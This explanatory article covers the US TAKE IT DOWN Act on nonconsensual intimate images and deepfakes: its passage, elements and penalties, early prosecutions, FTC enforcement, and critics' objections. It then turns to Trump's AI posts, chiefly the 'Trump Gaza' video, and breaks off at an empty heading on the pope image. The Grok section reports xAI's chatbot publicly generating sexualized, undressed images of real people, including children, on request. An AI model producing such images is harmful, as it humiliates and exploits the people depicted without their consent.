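# Donald Trump and AI deepfakes: the TAKE IT DOWN Act and his own posts

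## What the TAKE IT DOWN Act forbids and how it became law

The TAKE IT DOWN Act is a United States federal law that makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images fabricated with AI. It also requires websites and apps to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. President Donald Trump signed it on May 19, 2025. The name abbreviates "Tools to Address Known Exploitation by Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes on Websites and Networks."

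A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI so that a person appears to do or say something they did not. Nonconsensual intimate imagery, often called revenge porn, means nude or sexual images of an identifiable person published without their consent. These images can be real, such as a leaked private photograph, or fabricated, such as a sexual deepfake. Deepfakes also include material that isn't intimate, such as an AI video of a senator giving a speech she never gave.

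Trump's account on Truth Social, the social network his media company owns and where he posts most often, has posted AI-generated images and videos of him and his opponents both before and since the signing. Whether the law covers such posts depends on its definitions, which are much narrower than the word "deepfake" in its title suggests.

### The gap in earlier law

States legislated before Congress did. By August 2025 all fifty had some protection against nonconsensual intimate imagery, according to the National Association of Attorneys General, but many of those laws did not cover images made with software. In June 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee counted 20 states whose laws explicitly covered deepfakes (*Sen. Cruz Leads Colleagues in Unveiling Landmark Bill to Protect Victims*), and by February 2025 it counted 30 (*Cruz-Klobuchar Bill to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake ‘Revenge Porn’*).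 Penalties still differed from state to state, and prosecutors brought cases unevenly.

Before the TAKE IT DOWN Act, federal law let victims of the unauthorized spread of intimate images sue, but offered them nothing else. Congress created that right to sue in 2022. In *Federal Civil Action for Disclosure of Intimate Images* (2022), the Congressional Research Service called it the first federal law aimed at this conduct and said that no federal crime specifically covered it. Under section 6851 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*, a plaintiff who wins can recover either actual damages or a fixed $150,000, plus legal costs, and a judge can order the defendant to stop showing the image.

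A plaintiff has to know whom to sue, though, and has to pay for the case and relive the events in court. Suing the platform is usually hopeless, because Section 230 of the Communications Act protects online services from most civil liability for what their users post. Courts also had not settled whether the 2022 claim covers fabricated images, which its text never mentions. The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not resolve that question, since it gives victims no new right to sue. The U.S. Senate has since passed a separate bill, the DEFIANCE Act, that would rewrite the civil claim.

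### Elliston Berry's case and the passage of the bill

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, traces the bill to the family of Elliston Berry, of Aledo, Texas. On October 2, 2023, Berry, then 14, woke to frantic texts from a friend. A classmate had taken a picture from her Instagram account and run it through an AI program that appeared to remove her dress, according to CBS News' *Teen victim of AI-generated "deepfake pornography" urges Congress*. The classmate then opened Snapchat accounts, asked to follow other students and sent the fakes to those who accepted. Within a day, edited pictures of nine girls were going around the school, according to The Texas Tribune's *A Texas teen was the victim of fake AI nudes* (2025). The school identified the classmate within a week but did not tell the girls' families who it was, because the classmate was a minor.

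Berry's mother, Anna McAdams, phoned and emailed Snapchat and got no response. She began contacting politicians in December 2023, and Cruz's office answered the following April. Cruz later said he ordered his staff to get Snapchat's chief executive on the phone and that the pictures came down within two hours (Emily Goodin, 2025, *First Lady Pool Reports of March 3, 2025*). Berry told the broadcaster KTVZ that removal took nine months in all. Cruz argued for the 48-hour rule by contrasting the family's long wait with the quick removal after he stepped in, saying no family should need a senator to make the call.

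He introduced the bill in June 2024 with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, as a co-sponsor. Representatives Maria Elvira Salazar, a Florida Republican, and Madeleine Dean, a Pennsylvania Democrat, led the companion bill in the House. The Senate passed the first version unanimously, and congressional leaders put it into the 2024 year-end spending package. But it was dropped at the last stage, as Representative Debbie Dingell complained in the House debate (Congressional Record, 2025). The sponsors started again in the new Congress. On February 13, 2025, Senator Lisa Murkowski asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that succeeds if nobody objects and produces no vote count. The Congressional Record (2025) shows that nobody objected.

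Melania Trump promoted the bill at a Capitol roundtable on March 3 with Cruz, Salazar, other members of Congress and several victims. It was her first solo public appearance since she became first lady again, according to the Associated Press' *Melania Trump says it’s ‘heartbreaking’ to watch teens grapple with the fallout* (2025). She presented the bill as part of Be Best, her campaign for children's well-being and safety online. Sitting beside Berry, she said the family's appeals to social media companies "fell upon deaf ears." Francesca Mani, a 16-year-old from New Jersey who also advocated for the bill, argued that the 48-hour deadline would give victims "real, tangible protection," in the words of the White House's *Readout from First Lady Melania Trump’s Roundtable Discussion on Online Protection* (2025). The first lady credited Klobuchar by name but said she had expected more Democratic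 leaders to come. Ro Khanna of California was the only Democratic lawmaker in the room, as Goodin noted, though Democrats had sponsored the bill in both chambers.

It is hard to say how much her lobbying changed. The Senate had already passed the bill twice without her, but it had stalled in the House. The two most senior House Republicans, Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise, attended her roundtable. Berry was her guest the next evening at Trump's address to Congress, where he endorsed the bill and said he would use it himself.

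The House Committee on Energy and Commerce approved the companion bill by 49 votes to 1 on April 8, according to its report, *Tools to Address Known Exploitation by Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes on Websites* (2025). On April 28 the full House passed the Senate's bill by 409 to 2. The House Republican Cloakroom's *Monday, April 28th, 2025* (2025) lists 207 Republicans and all 202 Democrats who voted as supporting it. The two opponents, Republicans Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Eric Burlison of Missouri, feared censorship, as did some free-speech advocates. Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat's owner, Snap, had endorsed the bill.

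### The crime

The criminal part took effect on the day of the signing. Its definition of *intimate visual depiction* comes from the 2022 civil law. The term covers images and videos that show an identifiable person's uncovered genitals, pubic area or anus, or the nipple of a female past puberty. It also covers those that show sexual fluids on or leaving the person's body, or the person engaging in sexually explicit conduct, which another statute defines as intercourse and certain other sexual acts, actual or simulated.

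The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) then defines a *digital forgery* as an intimate visual depiction of an identifiable individual that someone has created with software, AI or other technological means, or by altering a real picture. A reasonable person viewing the depiction as a whole must also be unable to distinguish it from an authentic one, so cartoons and crude montages do not qualify. The sponsors seem to have tightened this test. In June 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee spoke of images "appearing to realistically depict an individual," and by the following February it spoke of images indistinguishable from authentic ones. Both times the committee presented the test as a way to keep the bill within the First Amendment. It is less clear whether an otherwise convincing nude with a visible "made with AI" label qualifies, since the label is arguably part of the whole that the reasonable person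 views.

To convict someone of publishing a digital forgery of an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly published it through an online service, and four further things:

- The person shown did not consent to the publication.
- That person had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting.
- What the image shows is not a matter of public concern.
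- The publisher intended to cause harm, or the publication did cause the person harm, which can be psychological, financial or reputational.

Consent must be affirmative, voluntary, and free of fraud or coercion. Agreeing to the making of an image, or sending it to a partner, does not count as consent to its publication. The harm element requires either intent to harm or actual harm, so a person who meant a fake as a joke can still commit the crime if it harms the person depicted. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the public-concern element appears to come from First Amendment case law, in which the Supreme Court counts speech as a matter of public concern when it relates to a political, social or other concern of the community, or is a subject of legitimate news interest. For authentic images of adults, Congress replaced the first item on the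 list with a requirement that prosecutors show the defendant knew or should have known that the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy when the image was made or obtained.

Congress did not define "publish" in the act, which could matter a great deal in schools. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that a court might not count sending an image to one other person by direct message as publishing it. At least one federal court, applying a different section of the Communications Act, has taken a broader view that included Twitter's direct messages.

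When the person shown is under 18, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly published the image with intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire. They do not have to address consent, public exposure or public concern, or prove that the image caused harm.

Threatening to publish such images is also a crime if the purpose is to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause mental distress. The maximum prison term is lower for threats involving forgeries than for those involving real images. Every offense can also bring a fine.

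| Offense | Maximum prison term, adult shown | Maximum prison term, minor shown |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing an authentic image | 2 years | 3 years |
| Publishing a digital forgery | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish an authentic image | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a digital forgery | 18 months | 30 months |

A court that convicts someone of publishing the material must also order them to pay the victim restitution and to forfeit it, along with any proceeds and property used in the crime.

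The law exempts authorized police and intelligence work. It also exempts people who share an image reasonably and in good faith with the police, in a legal proceeding, for medical or educational purposes, to report unlawful content, or to get help after receiving an unwanted picture. Other exceptions cover disclosures reasonably intended to help the person shown and people who publish images of themselves. Congress also excluded child pornography and obscene depictions of child sexual abuse, which older federal statutes already punish.

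Making a forgery is not an offense under the Act. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce wrote in its report that the bill covered "the creation and publication" of such images, but the enacted text punishes only publication and threats. Representative Gus Bilirakis made a similar mistake in the House debate when he said the bill would have fully criminalized the actions of a teacher in his Florida district who had used yearbook photographs to make explicit AI images of students. Bilirakis mentioned images in the teacher's possession but no publication. If the teacher showed them to nobody, the Act would not have applied to him.

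### Notice and removal

The second part of the law concerns platforms, which Congress gave a year, until May 19, 2026, to prepare. A *covered platform* is a website or app that serves the public and primarily provides a forum for content from its users, or one that deals in nonconsensual intimate imagery as a regular part of its business. Truth Social, Snapchat and X all fit the first description. The definition excludes broadband providers, email, and sites that mainly offer material they have selected themselves, such as a news site with a comment section.

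The person in the image, or someone they have authorized, makes the request. It must be written and signed, and include enough information for the platform to find the image, a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, and contact details. The platform must explain the process on its site in plain language, where users can easily find it.

After receiving a valid request, a platform must remove the image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours at the latest. In the same period, it must make reasonable efforts to find and remove any known identical copies. On its face, this duty does not extend to cropped or re-edited versions, so the victim would have to file another request to have those removed.

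A platform is not liable for removing an image in good faith if the facts available to it made unlawful publication apparent, even if the image later turns out to have been lawful. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, treats a platform's failure to reasonably comply as a violation of its rules against unfair or deceptive business practices. Congress also let the FTC enforce these requirements against nonprofit organizations, which it does not normally police.

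A removal request requires much less than a prosecution. The victim need not show harm, and the section contains no public-concern test. However, the removal provisions mention only intimate visual depictions, while the criminal provisions treat those and digital forgeries separately, so a platform could argue that it has no duty to remove fakes. The Congressional Research Service described both this argument and the response that Congress defined a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, so the broader term should include the narrower. The second reading fits the definitions better, and the word "Deepfakes" in the law's title suggests that Congress meant platforms to remove them.

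### Two examples

Suppose a student takes a clothed photograph of a classmate, uses an AI app to turn it into a realistic nude, and knowingly posts it on a public account under her name. The picture shows uncovered body parts that the definition lists, and her face makes her identifiable. It is a digital forgery because viewers could not tell it from a real photograph. If she is 16, prosecutors must also prove intent, and a wish to humiliate her is enough. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. If the fake is explicit enough to count as child pornography, the older statutes apply instead.

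If she is 18, prosecutors have to meet the law's conditions for adult victims. She did not consent, she never exposed her body in public, and a fake nude of an ordinary student is not a matter of public concern. Her distress counts as harm even if the poster claims to have meant none. The maximum sentence in that case is two years. Whatever her age, she can ask the platform to remove the picture and expect it to be gone within 48 hours. If the poster had only sent it to one friend by private message, the defense would argue that it was never published.

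Suppose someone makes a flawless AI video of a politician confessing to taking bribes and posts it a week before an election, without the politician's consent and with intent to do damage. The video may well cost the politician the race, but the Act does not cover it. Because it shows no nudity or sexual conduct, it is not an intimate visual depiction and therefore cannot be a digital forgery either. The platform has no duty under the Act to remove it, and if the politician has a remedy, it lies in some other law, such as defamation.

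A sexual fake of the same politician would pass that first test, and the next question would be whether what it shows is a matter of public concern. Dingell told the House that people had already used such images against women in public life, including her colleagues in Congress.

### The signing

Trump signed the bill in the White House Rose Garden with Berry, Mani, FTC commissioners and the chief executive of X, Linda Yaccarino, in the audience. Melania Trump spoke first. She called AI and social media "digital candy for the next generation" and said it was now up to the FTC and private companies to do their part. After signing, the president invited her to add her own name, and she did, though her signature has no legal effect.

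Trump's remarks at the signing, reproduced in The American Presidency Project's *Remarks on Signing the Take It Down Act* (2025), were imprecise on several points. He said that anyone who intentionally distributes explicit images without consent would face up to three years in prison, but the maximum is two years when the victim is an adult and three only when the victim is a minor. He called the Act the first federal law against distributing such images. It is the first to make the conduct a federal crime for the general public, but the civil law of 2022 came before it. He also thanked "99 Senators and 408 Members" for voting in favor, although the Senate had taken no recorded vote and 409 House members had voted for the bill.

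"We've all heard about deepfakes. I have them all the time," Trump said, and joked that Attorney General Pam Bondi had told him she was too busy to help. He did not say what those deepfakes showed, and the law he was about to sign covers them only if they showed him naked or in a sexual act.

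## How the Act has been enforced, and the objections to it

The Act's criminal provisions took effect the day Trump signed it. James Strahler II of Columbus, Ohio, the first person convicted under them, had by then been harassing women for about five months.

### The first conviction

In early 2025 a woman told police in Hilliard, Ohio, that she and her mother had received 31 calls and texts in nine days. They included threats of sexual assault, images of her changing clothes in her own home, and AI-made pictures of her having sex with male relatives. Strahler, whom she considered a friend, had been consoling her about the messages while sending them, according to Peter Beck, who surveyed the first cases under the Act for the newsletter Court Watch in July 2026. Strahler admitted sending them when police questioned him. They charged him with misdemeanors and released him, and he continued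 the harassment.

He sent AI videos of one woman to her co-workers. He also demanded nude photographs from his victims' mothers and threatened to circulate fakes of their daughters if they refused. More women came forward in June, the local police brought in the FBI, and prosecutors filed federal charges on June 23, 2025, according to A&E.

Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms and 100 web-based AI models on his phone, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio (*Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*). He had targeted at least six women, put the faces of local boys into sexual videos, and posted more than 700 images to a website dedicated to child sexual abuse. On April 7, 2026, he pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse, and publishing digital forgeries. On September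 8, a federal court sentenced him to 15 years in prison (Cole, 2026, *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*).

Only one of the four charges Beck lists from the indictment came from the Act. That charge, publishing digital forgeries of adults, carries at most two years, so even with consecutive sentences, at least 13 of those 15 years must come from the cyberstalking and child-abuse counts. The Act excludes obscene depictions of child sexual abuse, so prosecutors had to charge those under an older statute, which allows up to 20 years. Because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, the Act could apply only to what Strahler published between May 19, 2025, and his arrest the following month.

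In Iowa, Jack James Erselius, 20, was also sentenced to 15 years, in July 2026, after making AI images of real girls with their clothes removed. He was convicted of receiving child pornography and of 11 counts of cyberstalking, and the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Iowa (2026) named no Take It Down Act offense among his convictions. In the Ohio case, the Act added a conviction for the forged images of adult women themselves, in a state with no law specifically about deepfakes.

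### Other prosecutions and the website seizures

Two cases in Brooklyn show what the Act can do on its own. On May 20, 2026, prosecutors announced the arrests of Cornelius Shannon, 51, of New Jersey, and Arturo Hernandez, 20, of Texas, who were charged separately. Shannon allegedly published at least 360 albums of deepfake pornography showing about 90 women, which were viewed millions of times. Hernandez allegedly published about 113 albums showing about 50 women. Each man faces up to two years in prison, according to *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York. Both are presumed innocent.

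The alleged victims range from actresses and elected officials to private individuals. Beck reported that Hernandez made one album from graduation pictures in a high school yearbook. Prosecutors should have little trouble proving the public-concern element for the private women. Shannon's lawyers have a slightly stronger argument, since at least two of the women he allegedly depicted are politicians, but it is hard to see how a fake sex video would inform anyone about a public issue. Beck counted three defendants charged under the Act by July 2026, including Strahler, and reports of a fourth are hard to find.

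The Justice Department has also used the Act's forfeiture power. In June 2026 it obtained warrants to redirect two domains, CFake.com and SOCFake.com, to law enforcement notices. Prosecutors called this the first domain seizure under the Act, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). Italian police had found the site and passed evidence to France, where police arrested an alleged administrator in Nice on June 10. French investigators counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos depicting 14,000 people.

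The Act's definition of a digital forgery leaves unclear whether an openly labeled fake counts as one. CFake's landing page described its contents as digitally retouched pictures of well-known people. Prosecutors evidently thought the law covered the images despite this notice, and they persuaded a court to issue the warrants. But a warrant requires much less proof than a conviction, and a notice on a landing page is easier to miss than a label on the picture itself.

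State authorities have pursued similar sites under their own powers. In September 2026, Manhattan District Attorney Alvin Bragg announced the seizure of 12 sites that used the likenesses of 1,200 people (Cole, 2026, *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*).

### The FTC and the platforms

The platforms' duties began on May 19, 2026. The week before, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to remind 15 companies of the deadline, including Meta, TikTok, Snapchat, X, Reddit, Apple, Microsoft and the dating companies Bumble and Match Group (FTC, 2026). On May 19, the agency opened TakeItDown.ftc.gov, where people can report a platform that has ignored a valid removal request or has no process for making one.

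A day later the FTC sent warnings to a dozen "nudify" services, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. It told them they appeared to lack the required removal process and could face civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. If a court counted each ignored request as a violation, a hundred of them could cost a company $5.3 million.

The warnings were a first step and committed the agency to little. In its template, the FTC (2026) asks each company to get in touch within 48 hours and states that it has made no formal finding against the company. The agency quotes both legal definitions of a covered platform but doesn't specify which one the recipient meets. That could matter in court, because a company that only returns a finished picture to the customer who ordered it might argue that it runs no forum and publishes nothing.

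As of early December 2026, the FTC appears to have brought no case against any platform under the Act. In September it was still asking the public for complaints (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). In October the FTC (2026) sued a company that allegedly misled victims of "sextortion," blackmail that uses intimate images, by promising to identify their blackmailers and stop the attacks. That suit did not concern a platform's duty to remove content. The agency usually keeps its investigations confidential, so it may be preparing cases that are not yet public. Six months is also not long for a federal agency to build a case.

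### Grok and the limits of the law

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and answers users publicly on X. Around the start of 2026, people found that it would alter photographs of others, including children, to put them in bikinis or otherwise undress them. Musk helped popularize the trend. According to the technology blog Techdirt, he asked Grok to put his own head on a picture of a man in a bikini and called the result "perfect." As the press drew attention to the images of children, he warned that anyone using Grok that way would "suffer consequences."

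The Act does not cover a fake of an adult in an ordinary swimsuit, though most people would call such a picture sexualized. A bikini covers the body parts listed in the Act's definition, and the picture shows nothing else on that list. Publishing it is therefore not a crime under the Act, and the Act does not require X to remove it, however humiliated the woman may be. If Grok removes the bikini as well, the Act applies. If the bikini is transparent, lawyers could dispute whether those body parts are "uncovered." Sexualized images of real children may break the older child pornography laws.

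The distinction between making and publishing an image is harder to apply to Grok than to a private app. A nude that Grok generates in a private chat is not yet published. When someone asks for one in a public thread, however, Grok's account immediately posts the image there. The user who asked is the most obvious defendant, but could argue that xAI's system published it.

To convict the company, prosecutors would have to show that it published the image knowingly. The Congressional Research Service explains that this usually means actual awareness of what the material is, though courts have sometimes considered evidence of willful blindness. A company could plausibly deny knowing about one automated reply, but its denial would be weaker after weeks of news coverage. The Act's defense for those who merely provide access to a network does not cover creating the content, as Grok does.

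The FTC could not enforce the removal duty when the controversy began, because the duty did not take effect until months later. X was among the 15 companies that received Ferguson's reminder in May, but neither the FTC nor the Justice Department is known to have brought a case under the Act over Grok's images.

Others have done more. Police have arrested several people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, in some cases after X reported them, and a number of people have sued xAI over nonconsensual images. In July, San Francisco's city attorney demanded that Apple and Google remove 13 nudify apps from their stores. Minnesota targeted the technology itself by banning nudification, and xAI sued to block the ban. Mike Masnick of Techdirt thinks Grok's makers deserve shunning, but he called the ban "ridiculously overbroad" and probably unconstitutional. Congress avoided that dispute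 by not regulating the tools, so victims have no federal remedy under the Act until someone publishes an image.

### The argument over notice and removal

Supporters of the Act emphasize how fast these images spread. Elliston Berry's pictures went around her school within a day, and a criminal trial a year later would not have undone that. Before May 2026, no federal law required a platform to act on an adult victim's request. A platform can restore a picture it took down by mistake, but if it wrongly leaves one up, people who see it can't be made to forget it. This is a strong argument for a short deadline, and several of the companies that have to meet it endorsed the bill.

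Few critics dispute that nonconsensual intimate imagery is harmful. The law professor Jess Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, called it "a serious and gendered harm" and the Act "a weapon of mass censorship." Much of the criticism is about the incentives the Act gives platforms. A platform risks a penalty of $53,088 if it wrongly keeps an image up, but is protected from liability if it takes down a lawful one in good faith. With 48 hours to decide, a cautious company will delete first, and the image might be a performer's own paid pornography or a news photograph of a naked protester.

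The Act gives the person who posted a removed image no right to contest the removal. US copyright law, which also relies on removal notices, lets the poster send a counter-notice asking for the material to be restored. Defenders can point out that the Act protects platforms from liability only for good-faith removals where unlawful publication was apparent from the facts, and that platforms are free to run their own appeals, but neither gives the poster any rights. Congress could have let posters send a counter-notice and kept the image down while the platform reviewed it, with little harm to victims.

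False reports are a related worry because the Act, unlike copyright law, does not make people who knowingly misrepresent a claim liable for damages. Having to sign a request and give contact details should still deter some pranksters. A platform may also refuse a plainly invalid request, such as one about a picture of a clothed politician at a podium. Requests are harder to judge when the image is explicit and only consent is in dispute, since a moderator can seldom establish consent in two days. There is still little public evidence on how often people abuse the process.

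Companies cannot search end-to-end encrypted messages for an image or its copies, because only the sender and recipient can read them. Congress exempted email from the removal duty but not private messages. *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act*, from Digital Watch, reports that the FTC counts messaging services among those the law can cover. Critics fear that companies will weaken encryption or scan messages on users' phones to comply.

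Those companies have a fair defense in the text of the Act. A request must contain enough information for the platform to find the image, the duty to remove copies covers only known ones, and the FTC can punish only a failure to "reasonably comply." A service that cannot see an image can argue that it has complied, but the agency or a judge would have to agree. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also considers it unclear how broadly the FTC will read the word "service."

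### What the courts have yet to settle

The criminal provisions are easier to defend under the Constitution than the removal rule. They punish speech for its content, so a court might apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a law is the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest. The highest courts of Illinois, Indiana, Minnesota, Nebraska, Texas and Vermont have upheld similar state laws, most of them under that standard, though one did so in an opinion that does not bind other courts. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the federal provisions, like those laws, have a demanding mental-state requirement, focus on identifiable people, and make exceptions for matters of public concern.

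The state cases largely concerned real images, where the injury is the exposure of something private. A forgery exposes nothing real, so a court would need a somewhat different reason to uphold the Act's ban on forgeries, perhaps one closer to defamation. In August 2026 a federal appeals panel held that the First Amendment protects possessing AI-made child abuse images at home if they show no real child. The Act could still be upheld under that ruling, because it applies only to identifiable people and only to publication or the threat of it. The state laws that the six courts upheld contain nothing like the Act's notice-and-removal rule, so those rulings offer it much less support.

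Because Strahler pleaded guilty, prosecutors didn't have to argue these issues at trial, including the meaning of "publish." He had posted images on the web and sent them directly to people. If a court found "publish" ambiguous, it might apply the rule of lenity, which resolves doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favor. That would help a student who sent a fake to one friend, but it would do little for Shannon or Hernandez, whose alleged albums were on websites with large audiences.

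The FTC's position is that platforms must remove deepfakes as well as real images, though a court need not agree. The agency told the public that the duty includes deepfakes in text carried by the Hays Post's *Was your intimate image shared online without your consent?* (2026). Its warnings to the nudify services would also make little sense if the duty covered only real images.

Section 230 is a more serious obstacle. Congress did not explain how the new duty fits with the older immunity for services that host other people's content. If the FTC sued a platform for ignoring removal requests, the platform could cite that immunity and ask the judge to dismiss the case. The Congressional Research Service says the FTC might respond that Congress had implicitly repealed the immunity for such cases, and the judge would then consider whether both laws can be given effect. Platforms have raised Section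 230 against the FTC before, with mixed results. A court would probably hesitate to hold that Congress created a removal duty nobody could enforce, but the defense is a real risk for the agency's first case. Section 230 does not block federal criminal charges.

### Who controls enforcement, and Trump's remark

In his address to Congress on March 4, 2025, Trump said he looked forward to signing the bill and would use it for himself too, claiming that nobody was treated worse online than he was. He may well have been joking. Critics took the remark seriously because the removal rule has no exception for matters of public concern, so a realistic sexual satire of a president is subject to the same removal requests as a sexual deepfake of a teenager. Trump was also gaining control of the FTC, which punishes platforms for refusing those requests. Two weeks after the speech, he dismissed its two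 Democratic commissioners.

Critics fear that the FTC will pursue platforms the president dislikes and spare those he favors. Techdirt points to the agency's record under other laws. In June 2026 the FTC sued a nonprofit that provides education on transgender health, a month after a federal court had found that the agency's investigation of the group violated the First Amendment. Masnick called the suit baseless and meant to punish speech.

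The FTC's work under the Act so far shows little sign of this. Its reminders went to companies of many kinds, and the nudify services are an uncontroversial target. Truth Social was not on the list of 15, although it has the same duties as X. It is much smaller than most of the companies on the list, which may fully explain its absence. The FTC also has to persuade a federal judge before it can collect a civil penalty. This protects platforms willing to go to court, but a platform that wants to avoid a case may give in after receiving a letter.

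As of December 2026, no removal request by Trump was publicly known, nor was any FTC action or prosecution on his behalf. A request could have stayed private, since the Act does not require platforms to publish the ones they receive. The Act would not help him against mockery that shows him clothed.

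## The Gaza video and the image of Trump as pope

On February 25, 2025, Trump's account posted an AI video of Gaza rebuilt as a Trump resort, with him in swimming trunks. On May 2, four days after Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, it posted an AI picture of him dressed as pope. These are two of the best-known AI posts from the first months of his second term. The Act covers neither, because neither shows the nudity or sexual conduct its definition requires.

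### The "Trump Gaza" video

On February 4, 2025, at a news conference with Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, Trump said the United States would take over the Gaza Strip, which the war between Israel and Hamas had left in ruins. He said it would own the territory, level the wrecked buildings and turn Gaza into "the Riviera of the Middle East." Roughly 1.8 million people would have to leave, according to PBS News. His officials soon said the relocation would be temporary, but Trump then told reporters that letting Palestinians return would be "a big mistake." He later appeared to soften the plan and said he was only recommending it, according to RTHK's *Gaza as gold resort posted on Trump social media* (2025).

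The video appeared on Trump's Truth Social account at 11:51 p.m. on February 25, according to FOX 13's *Trump shares apparent AI video offering ‘what's next’ for Gaza* (2025). The post had no caption, and the video runs for about half a minute. It opens on masked gunmen and children picking through rubble, with the words "Gaza 2025" and "What's Next?", then shows a beachfront with palm trees and glass towers. Elon Musk, then an adviser to Trump, eats by the sea and dances under falling banknotes, and bearded belly dancers perform on the sand. A child holds a golden balloon of Trump's head, and a giant gold statue of him stands in the city. Trump dances with a belly dancer, then lies shirtless beside Netanyahu at a pool with a cocktail. The video's AI-generated song includes the words "no more tunnels, no more fear."

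Solo Avital and Ariel Vromen, Israeli-born filmmakers who live in the United States, made the Gaza video. Their Los Angeles company, EyeMix Visuals, produces commercials partly with AI. In an NBC News interview carried in NBC Boston's *‘Trump Gaza' AI video creators*, they said they were testing a program called Arcana by trying to finish a video in eight hours. They had no subject until Trump announced his Gaza plan on television. Vromen was in Las Vegas at the time, and the joke became that Trump wanted to turn Gaza into Vegas. They finished on February 6, according to records they showed NBC.

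Vromen posted the video on his Instagram page, which had 138,000 followers, and took it down after about three hours. He told NBC he removed it because some brands didn't understand the context. Avital told the Guardian that he had talked Vromen into removing it because "it might be a little insensitive" (Ahmed, 2025, *Creator of ‘Gaza Riveria’ AI video shared by Trump speaks out*).

Neither man says he knows how the video reached Trump nearly three weeks later. Vromen had sent an early version to the actor Mel Gibson, whom Trump had named a special ambassador to Hollywood. Gibson told them he had shown some of their other work to people close to Trump but denied passing on this video. It could also have reached Trump without Gibson, since NBC found several pro-Israel accounts that had shared it in the days after Vromen posted it, though it had not spread far.

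The makers call the video satire, but they describe its target differently. Avital told the Guardian he was mocking a "megalomaniac idea about putting statues" in Gaza. Vromen said the bearded dancers made fun of Hamas, and he told NBC that Trump's proposal was one of the few forward-thinking ideas for the region. He called their intentions "mixed," partly a reaction to startling news and partly a thought that "maybe there is a vision behind it."

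They agree that Trump should not have posted the video as he did. Avital said Trump posted it "without our consent or knowledge" and without any context. Vromen said Trump had "stolen our content." Jonathan Yunger, chief executive of Arcana Labs, thought the video broke no laws, but he called Trump's posting it as his own one of the most insane things he had ever seen.

### How people received the video

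In Gaza, where many residents had little or no internet, an NPR producer showed the clip to Mohamed Abdelrahman, 20. "We won't be lured by a few statues and money," he said, according to WHYY's *Trump’s social media video garners pushback from Arabs and Muslims*. Basem Naim of Hamas said Trump was again proposing ideas that ignored Palestinians' culture and interests (NDTV's *How Hamas Reacted To Donald Trump's AI-Generated Video Of Gaza*). Young Palestinians responded with their own video, in which they declared that Gaza would always remain Palestinian (TRT World's *Palestinians counter Trump's AI fantasy with powerful message of defiance*, 2025).

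Other governments had mostly objected to the plan itself, before the video appeared. The rulers of Jordan, Egypt and Saudi Arabia had rejected it, according to Al-Monitor's *Trump’s AI Gaza video elicits mockery from Middle East social media users* (2025). Ireland's deputy prime minister, Simon Harris, had called Trump's comments "very concerning" three weeks earlier. Israel's government did not respond directly to the video, though Netanyahu had praised the plan.

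Some of the anger came from Trump's own supporters. On Truth Social, self-described fans called the clip "horrible" and in "very poor taste," and Christians among them objected to the gold statue as an idol. One called it "a symbol of the antichrist," according to EBU Spotlight's *Trump shares AI video depicting vision*. Faye Nemer, a Trump voter who runs a Middle Eastern American chamber of commerce in Dearborn, Michigan, asked him to take the clip down. By the next morning the clip had more than 10.5 million views on Instagram, and some commenters wondered whether someone had hacked his accounts (The Express Tribune's *Trump faces backlash over AI video of Gaza* (2025)).

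Trump does not appear to have explained the video or where he got it. When NPR asked about it, White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly defended the plan instead, without describing the video as a joke. She called Trump "a visionary" and said Palestinians would be able to "resettle in new, beautiful communities."

### How satire became promotion

Avital blamed the missing context. The friends who first saw the clip knew its makers and knew it was a joke, so they saw the gold statue as ridicule. But Trump, who was proposing the resort, posted the clip on his account without a caption. FOX 13 described the images as "supporting his touted vision." EBU Spotlight saw no evidence that anyone connected to the White House had made the video, but thought sharing it through official accounts suggested support for what it showed. Kelly's answer made that interpretation more likely.

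In *Unintended Masterpiece*, the writer Ronen Eidelman (2025) compares the video to "over-identification," a tactic that the philosopher Slavoj Žižek described in the 1990s. The artist using it embraces an ideology more enthusiastically than its own believers do, until the parts they would rather leave unsaid become embarrassing. The tactic depends on a target who can be embarrassed, but Eidelman points out that Trump has gilded his own homes, so a gold statue might flatter him. Eidelman concludes that the video works as propaganda for Trump's supporters while exposing the plan to its critics.

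Those audiences were not so clearly separate. Many of the Christians who recoiled from the statue were Trump supporters, and they reacted before they could have known it was meant as mockery. Some of the satire evidently still came through when Trump posted the video. But Vromen partly liked the plan, and the video never shows anyone being forced to leave Gaza, which was the part of the proposal that critics compared to ethnic cleansing. Leaving that out made the video easy to use as an advertisement.

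### The image of Trump as pope

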